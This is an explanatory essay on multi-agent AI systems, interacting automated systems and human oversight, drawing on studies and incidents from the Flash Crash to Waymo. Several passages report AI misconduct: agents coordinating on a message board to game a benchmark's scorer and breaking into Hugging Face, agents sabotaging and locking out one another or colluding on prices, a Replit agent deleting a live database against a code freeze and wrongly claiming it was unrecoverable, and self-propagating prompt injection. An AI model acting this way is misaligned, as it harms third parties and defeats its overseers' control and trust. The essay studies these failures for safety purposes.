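The effect of the number of workers is easier to study when everything else stays fixed. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) divided one job in several ways. The job was to work out the value-added tax on a sale, often between two countries. This requires five decisions: what kind of product it is, which country's rules apply, what the rate is, whether the sale is exempt, and whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. The last decision depends on all the others.

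An ordinary program passed the work to one, two, three or five workers and sent back any record that broke the formatting or consistency rules. The comparison was a single agent without this program. Each design worked through 40 invented cases five times. Santos then repeated the test with three kinds of fault: a worker that timed out, a brief outage of a shared tool, and a false record in the correct format. The table leaves out the outage, which barely changed accuracy.

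| Design | Normal accuracy | After a timeout | After a false record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no outside program | 75.5% | 73.5% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 31.0% |

Two or three workers did best under normal conditions, as one would expect if both very large and very small jobs cause errors. The places where errors first appeared fit this explanation. Dividing the work more finely mostly moved the errors to a later step. The single agent went wrong most often when choosing the country, while with five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the final decision, where one worker had to make sense of four records it hadn't written.

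But the study was small, and its result fell short of the standard Santos had set in advance, which was that two or three workers had to do clearly better than both one and five. Their lead over five was within the range of chance. Their lead over a single agent was also uncertain after Santos gave that agent a longer prompt to match the two-worker team's token use. Teams often use more tokens than single agents. Santos cites an Anthropic report in which a team of research agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. By Anthropic's figures, such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents use about four times as many.

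Of the three faults, timeouts and outages did little harm because the system noticed them and tried again. The one-worker design improved after a timeout, apparently because starting over gave it more attempts at passing the checks, though at nearly three times the usual cost. The false record got past those checks and did the most harm in teams of two or more workers, where other workers treated it as fact. The system later replaced the record in about 78% of cases, but often with another wrong one or after other workers had used it.

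Santos inserted the false record after the single agent had finished its work, so that agent's 56% can't be fairly compared with the other designs' results. The designs with one to five workers all received the record during the work, so they can be compared with each other.

The Dublin importer's misread Swedish invoice spread the same way as this false record. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a similar example from forecasting, where later agents in a sequence settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found solid evidence.

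### Turning silent failures into visible ones

A team of agents can be useful even if it doesn't get more tasks right. *SheetMind* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 221 spreadsheet tasks. One agent did the editing, either alone or with a manager that first split the request into sub-tasks, a reviewer that checked each edit, or both. The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini.

| Team | Correct | Silently wrong | Visible failure |
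|---|---|---|---|
| Editor only | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| Editor and reviewer | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Manager and editor | 57% | 25% | 19% |
| All three | 58% | 24% | 18% |

The reviewer raised accuracy, but the manager had no significant effect on it. But when the manager joined the editor and reviewer, the share of files that looked finished but were wrong fell from 35% to 24%. Most of that drop came from files becoming visible failures instead, where either the system reported that it hadn't finished or a requested chart was missing. A list of sub-tasks probably helps because the system can detect when one is incomplete.

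The manager removed about 12 silent failures per 100 tasks and added about 13 visible ones. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the manager is worth having if a silent failure does at least 1.1 times as much harm as a visible one. For an accountant, a wrong total that goes unnoticed usually does far more harm than a job she has to redo.

Splitting the work helped most with formulas, which often take several operations. It seemed to hurt with pivot tables, automatic summaries that the editor could already make with a single command, although the outcome changed on only three tasks. Chen and colleagues also found that a reviewer has to be asked the right question. When they asked it whether the whole sub-task was complete, it rejected 76% of edits, nearly all of which had run successfully, because later steps were still to come. It rejected 4% when they asked only whether the latest edit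 had done what it was meant to do.

The editor's tools affected accuracy far more than the size of the team did. Replacing about 30 high-level commands, such as "create chart", with eight basic cell operations lowered accuracy by 47 percentage points. The manager and reviewer together raised it by three points.

### Dividing work between a model and an ordinary program

Some of the work may not need a language model. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three ways to answer questions about a program's source code, such as which user inputs reach a database. In the first, a model wrote a search query in a specialised language. In the second, it filled in a form with a few fixed fields, and an ordinary program turned the form into a query. In the third, an agent chose among five search tools, read the results and decided what to do next, for up to ten steps.

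Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model to complete all three tests, got the right result in 58% of runs with the form, 43% with direct writing and 25% with the agent. The agent used about eight times as many tokens as the form and solved no task that the form couldn't. Small models gained less from the form because they filled it in incorrectly in 35 to 47% of runs.

Narasimhan suggests that the agent's errors compounded over an average of 4.8 steps per run. At 90% accuracy per step, about 60% of such runs would succeed. Compounding alone would explain the result only if accuracy were nearer 75%, but Narasimhan didn't measure accuracy per step. The scoring may also have lowered the agent's score, because its written answers had to match a search result. A more lenient comparison raised its score to 35%, still the lowest of the three.

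The study covered 20 tasks and used open models that newer ones have since surpassed. Its agent also worked alone, so the study provides little evidence about hand-offs between agents. But it does show that dividing the work well can leave the model with fewer decisions. The importer could apply this to currency conversion by having a model read an untidy invoice and a few lines of ordinary code multiply the amount by the exchange rate, since the code won't make arithmetic slips.

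### Do these effects shrink as models improve?

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest results from Kim and colleagues cover three models from late 2025 (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) on 100 web research tasks.

| Model | Single agent | Independent agents | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
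| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

Teams helped the two weaker single agents much more than the strongest one, which fits the idea that teamwork helps less as single agents improve. Using independent agents no longer hurt performance with either Gemini model, but it still did with GPT-5.2. The formula that Kim and colleagues had fitted to older models wrongly predicted for each of the three models that the hybrid team would do best. Rules about which team to use may therefore go out of date quickly.

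Silent failures may disappear more slowly than visible ones as models improve. In the spreadsheet study, the agent never finished in 59% of failures with GPT-3.5, 42% with GPT-5-mini and 30% with GPT-5. The share of failures with wrong values in the file rose from 24% to 28% to 34%. GPT-5 failed less often overall, but a larger share of its failures were hard to see. A manager that exposes such failures could remain useful after it stops improving accuracy.

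### When division helps, and how to test it

Dividing work among agents seems most likely to help when the parts need little from each other and a single agent struggles with the whole. Something must also compare or check the results when they are combined. That check must cover content as well as format and use information that the workers didn't all share, since agents built on similar models often give the same wrong answer. If one command or a short program can do a part, giving that part its own agent mostly adds a hand-off.

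To test the first condition, researchers could change how much the parts depend on each other and keep the rest of the work the same. The importer could process 200 invoices that each stand alone, and then the same 200 with credit notes that refer back to earlier invoices. If dependence harms teams, a team's lead over a single agent should shrink in the second version. The team and the single agent would need the same token budget in one round and a larger one in another, to show whether the team was worse at the work or had just run out of tokens.

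To test checking fairly, researchers would insert the same false record at the same point in every design, before any later step had used it, and count how many runs corrected it, stopped with a visible error or passed it on. Santos estimates that confirming the differences in the VAT study would take about 90 cases, a little over twice as many as the study had. A test of that size is small enough for developers to repeat with each new generation of models.

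## What happens when automated systems act on one another?

Automated systems also affect one another when they weren't designed to work as a team. Programs with different owners react to each other in markets, and automatic processes inside a single company can interact in ways their designers didn't expect. AI agents are new to these settings, but pricing, trading and cloud-computing software has interacted for years, and investigators have documented some of the resulting accidents in detail.

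### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

The biologist Michael Eisen recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that in 2011 his laboratory wanted another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

The new copies belonged to two sellers who let programs set their prices. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's. Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million on Amazon* gives the second ratio as 1.270589.

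This is a feedback loop, in which each program's output comes back to it as input. Each time both programs updated, the price rose by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $40 book passes $23 million after 56 rounds. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and lowered it.

Either rule would have changed the price once and then stopped if the rival's price had been fixed. Together they kept raising both prices, because the product of the two ratios was above 1. If bordeebook had matched profnath's price, the product would have been 0.9983 and both prices would have drifted slowly down. The loop did little harm, since shoppers could ignore the price. Such loops are more dangerous in financial markets, because programs there do the buying too.

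### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, suddenly fell by nearly 1,000 points. It recovered quickly and ended the day down 348 points, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* describes a crisis in futures contracts followed by one in individual shares.

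At 2:32 pm, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) puts their value at $4.1 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished within 20 minutes, whereas the same investor had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts.

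High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. These programs avoid holding many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

This reselling raised the trading volume, which set the pace of the original sale. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, the selling program would offer 3,600 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts around twice as fast, volume would double and the program would offer 7,200, even though no new buyer had appeared. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but on this occasion the market could not.

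Buyers withdrew as the price fell. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange halted E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

By then the trouble had reached individual shares. Many firms' trading systems stop when prices move sharply, so that staff can check for faulty data. Each firm had good reason to stop, but when many did so together, some shares were left with almost no buyers. Some shares sold for $100,000, while others sold for a cent because orders to sell at any price met placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use.

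Tight coupling left no time for anyone to see the pattern and step in. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints one of the regulators' lessons, that interacting trading programs "can quickly erode liquidity and result in disorderly markets". Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share broker, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of unintended trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a decision made nine years earlier. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

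Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent these to the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

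In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last one.

When the scheme opened, seven servers handled its orders correctly. On the eighth, the same setting activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but didn't send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. While still looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

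The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to the router. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average pace, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second. Other investors were affected too, as the price of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

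### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On 19 and 20 October 2025, many of its services in Northern Virginia failed after two copies of the same program interfered with each other, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. To reach it, they look up its network addresses in a directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes an updated plan of which addresses the directory should contain. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, work independently in separate locations and install the latest plan, so the directory stays up to date even if one of them fails. On 19 October, events ran in this order:

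1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, which was true, and began installing it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took the newest and quickly installed it everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor finished its job by deleting plans much older than its own, including the one that had just gone into use.

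DynamoDB's main entry was now empty, and the deletion had left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. The Dublin importer's double payment also came from a race condition, between the bank's confirmation and the ledger agent's new order.

Engineers restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. During the outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them. Renewing all the registrations took so long that renewals expired before completion and went back in the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the software.

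New servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks repeatedly rejected healthy equipment and then accepted it again. The extra load slowed the checks, which triggered another safeguard that took working capacity out of service. The resulting connection errors stopped only after engineers switched this safeguard off. In the cascade AWS describes, several of the later failures came from mechanisms for recovering from failure.

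### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can attack vulnerable software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to communicate, and a group of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

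Roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. The benchmark's developers estimated that 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. The main reason was to understand or reach the scoring software for about 60% of them, and to find solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. An agent could have several reasons, and 21 mentioned helping other agents.

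Much of this effort came from the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, and the agents had worked out early on how to produce the answers the test required, so they could have passed by submitting those. As with the imaginary contact list in the AI Village, the agents acted on a shared false belief, which this time helped lead hundreds of them to enter another company's computers.

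The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand soon took part, though at least one agent decided not to.

A test of one agent could have revealed the tendency to cheat, but not how agents recruited each other, divided up the work or gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the safety tests that developers publish with new models barely cover groups of agents, and that tests of single agents can't show how a group will develop.

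The evidence has gaps because Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the research model themselves and relied on AI agents to read most of the records. They sometimes caught those agents' mistakes only much later. They also found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped. The agents they studied never found a general way to fool the scorer during the study period.

### Experiments with interacting agents

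Controlled experiments can show the effects of interaction more clearly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different new language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

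All the tested models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each order was reasonable, and the conflict could not have arisen with a single agent. Newer models usually reached a truce. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in one, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were settled by force or never settled. But greater skill also made models quicker to use force, and the strongest often locked the others out before negotiating.

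Other experiments in the series produced congestion and collusion. When agents had to share a limited job queue and couldn't coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs. In a pricing game, sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

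Another experiment compared groups of agents with single agents. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and each agent held only some of the decisive facts. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17 to 36% of the time. The models could evidently judge the facts, so the groups failed because of what the agents told each other and whom they believed.

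Anthropic designed these situations to bring out problems, and all the agents in a group ran on the same model. Such agents tend to make the same choice at the same time. For example, 18 of 30 programming agents gave their code branches the same name. Groups of different models may behave differently. The experiments show that capable agents can fail together, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

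An attacker can also plant a fault and let it spread in the same ways. A common method is prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an agent will read. Some injected instructions tell the agent to copy them into its own messages, and Anderson traces research on these back to at least 2024. A 2026 study that Anderson also cites found that a related danger, misaligned ideas and behaviours spreading from agent to agent, is easy to reduce at present. A planted fault can also be a lie. In another Anthropic experiment, agents chose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Attackers can also deliberately arrange a combination of conditions that would almost never occur by chance.

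### Could a test of the parts have caught these failures?

People often call failures like these emergent, meaning they belong to the whole system rather than to any of its parts. If that is right, testing each part alone should have missed them.

| Case | Would testing one part have caught it? | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Book prices | Only if someone had asked for a maximum price | Running the two pricing rules against each other |
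| Flash Crash | Partly, since the selling program ignored price | A simulated market with many trading programs |
| Knight Capital | Yes | Retesting the old code or comparing the eight servers |
| AWS outage | Probably not | Two Enactors, with one badly delayed |
| Hugging Face incident | Partly, since a lone agent may also try to cheat | Many agents with impossible tasks and a shared system |
| Conflicting rewrite orders | No | Two agents with different orders |

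Knight Capital is the weakest example of emergence. The old code was broken, and a test in 2005 could have shown this. The SEC adds that a simple written rule to double-check the installation could have prevented the event. For the book prices and the conflicting orders, by contrast, even perfect tests of each part might have found no faults.

The remedies in the last column are all conventional, and sceptics can fairly say that many "emergent" failures are ordinary design errors. The AWS failure happened because a check went out of date before a program acted on it, a problem programmers have long known about. A program that sells billions of dollars of futures regardless of price is poorly designed, whatever other programs do.

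The Hugging Face incident also had ordinary causes. OpenAI's report describes agents leaving each other notes as early as May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board during an ExploitGym evaluation. The responders advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do.

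The group may not have changed its members much. Anderson points out that agents probably wouldn't have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to recruit. Working together also doesn't always make agents more capable. In an Anthropic test, 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 software vulnerabilities, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group used about four times as many tokens and could search more widely. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token.

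Design errors can still be hard to find in advance. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such processes in more than five trillion. Most of these orders are harmless, and a test at normal speed will cover only a few. Engineers can check every order in a small simplified model, but they have to know which processes to include.

The sceptical reading is also close to the interaction view, since Leveson too regards most accidents as design errors, but in the design of the whole system. The main practical difference between cases is whether anyone can test the whole system. AWS and Knight each owned all the parts that failed and could have tested them together. But neither bookseller could have tested the other's program, and no trading firm could have tested its software with its competitors' before the Flash Crash.

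### Limits that don't depend on the cause

When nobody can test the whole system, it helps to have safeguards that work whatever has gone wrong. A stock market circuit breaker, for example, halts trading when prices move too far or too fast, regardless of the reason.

The five-second halt in the Flash Crash is good evidence that a brief pause can break such a loop. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that one firm placed only sell orders from 2:32 to 2:51 pm. The firm therefore kept selling for several minutes after the halt, yet the price recovered. The halt seems to have worked by giving buyers time to return, even though the original cause remained. Individual shares had no comparable halt across all exchanges until regulators later introduced one, and some kept trading at absurd prices during the crash. However, this is a single event, and buyers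 might have returned without the halt once prices were low enough.

Circuit breakers can also backfire. In January 2016, China began closing its stock markets for the day after a fall of 7%. Prices fell that far twice in the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. Investors probably made the falls steeper by hurrying to sell before the market closed. A halt works best when it is short or when traders have little to gain from trading before it starts.

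The other cases point to similar limits. Knight had already set a maximum position for its account and needed only to connect it to the router. It had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, but had fixed that fault without asking whether it could stop erroneous orders in general. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove when health checks fail, which would contain the damage when a safeguard acts by mistake as well as when there is a real fault.

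AI agents can have the same kinds of limit, such as a maximum number of requests per minute or a cap on spending. They are harder to contain than a pricing program, because a capable agent may look for a way around a limit that blocks its task. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* quotes OpenAI's plan to reward models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping safely. Such training could make agents less likely to try to get around a limit, but the limit should still be built into software that the agents can't change.

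The Dublin importer's bank could have its payment system refuse any transfer that would take total payments to a supplier above the sum of that supplier's approved invoices. That rule would have stopped the second €6,000 payment even if nobody had considered weekends.

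## Do people in the loop catch failures or add new ones?

A spending limit can't detect a mix-up between Swedish kronor and Danish kroner. The Dublin importer relied on its accountant to catch that kind of error, but she approved the wrong amount.

The case for having a person in her position is still strong. People notice absurd results that nobody wrote a rule against, such as an order for ten times as much material as the firm has ever needed. They know things that never reach the software, such as what a supplier said on the phone, and they can stop everything before they understand what is wrong. In the personal-assistant system that Wu ran, people reading the output found most of the silent failures. But people also get bored, lose skills they no longer use and may need more time than the system allows.

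### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why a person may be a poor safeguard for an automated plant. Designers often automate because they think operators are unreliable. They then leave operators the tasks they couldn't automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

It is hard for people to monitor a machine for failures. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The machine can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen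 and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who has spent years watching may be a beginner again when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but someone who must act at once doesn't have that time.

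Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, where people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a worry that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running the plants manually, and that their successors wouldn't have those skills. The importer could face the same problem when its accountant retires and someone who has never entered an invoice by hand takes over.

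Her paper relies mostly on examples and gives few measurements. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea to training, procedures and design, which can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the speed readings unreliable. The autopilot switched itself off, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.

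The captain was on a rest break. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. A warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the software treated it as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off.

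Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They took over in the conditions Bainbridge had described, with little practice, little time and a machine whose behaviour was hard to interpret. But other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and kept control.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from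 a crosswalk.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. She had been looking at her phone for about a third of the trip and looked up about a second before impact.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and thought that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier and had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, so the design relied on one person's constant attention in conditions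 where people tend to lose it.

### The San Francisco blackout

In Tempe one person had to react to one car, but in San Francisco hundreds of cars depended on the same group of people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars sometimes ask a remote team to confirm that it is safe to go. The team advises the car but doesn't drive it, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes.

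Waymo (2026) told California's regulator in a filing that some signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the remote team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 15, so cars hardly wait. If a blackout doubles the requests to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front. A test of one car would not reveal this delay, because the car would send a sensible request and the team would answer it promptly.

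Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops involved dark signals, and Waymo says the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. The fleet successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. But at least three cars hindered emergency services, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, in which San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) describes a city hearing in March 2026. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, not cars.

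Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify cars of local power outages so that they send fewer of them. At the hearing, it declined to say how many remote operators it has per car, a ratio that matters more when the same problem makes every car request confirmation than on an ordinary day.

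### An agent that ignored a stop order

People can also fail to stop a system because nothing enforces their instructions. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it.

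Lemkin was present and alert, and his order was explicit. But the order was only more text in the model's input, and the software let the agent delete the data without his approval. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, so that the agent couldn't reach live data while building. These accounts come from the two men's public posts, and no official body investigated.

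*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a similar incident. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

### How closely people check their agents

Coding agents provide most of the data on approvals, because many of them ask before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who use its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

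Many people stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be a change from approving every step to watching and stepping in, as Anthropic suggests, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety because the most common reasons for them were to add missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to deal with an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

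People who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. They found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after the researchers allowed for how much each developer used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

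Careless approval contributes to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had switched off the prompts or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

### Three measurements of what people catch

To measure how often people would stop dangerous requests, researchers have to insert some, because surveys and logs can't show this. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

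Yan found much better results. People without a software background supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages, and participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people who saw an ordinary approval prompt blocked 45% of unsafe requests.

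Bad requests were much more common in the two smaller studies, making up 39% of the total in one and half in the other. Participants in both were also there to supervise, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. The studies differ in too many ways to separate the effects of these two differences, but the pattern fits Bainbridge's point about rare events. Real work is probably more like Anthropic's test in this respect, although its testers weren't risking their own projects.

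People miss flaws in finished work too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a coding agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes silently flawed and sometimes visibly broken. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* appears to describe the same study. Participants missed the silent flaws but felt confident, because they ran general checks that weren't designed to expose a particular fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists other shortcuts, such as treating fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, or assuming an agent will do what its plan says.

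### What a person adds to an automatic check

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments comparing people, AI, and the two working together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in decisions, such as whether an image is fake, while results for creating content were more promising. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) overstates the average result by citing it as showing that teams did worse than either people or AI alone.

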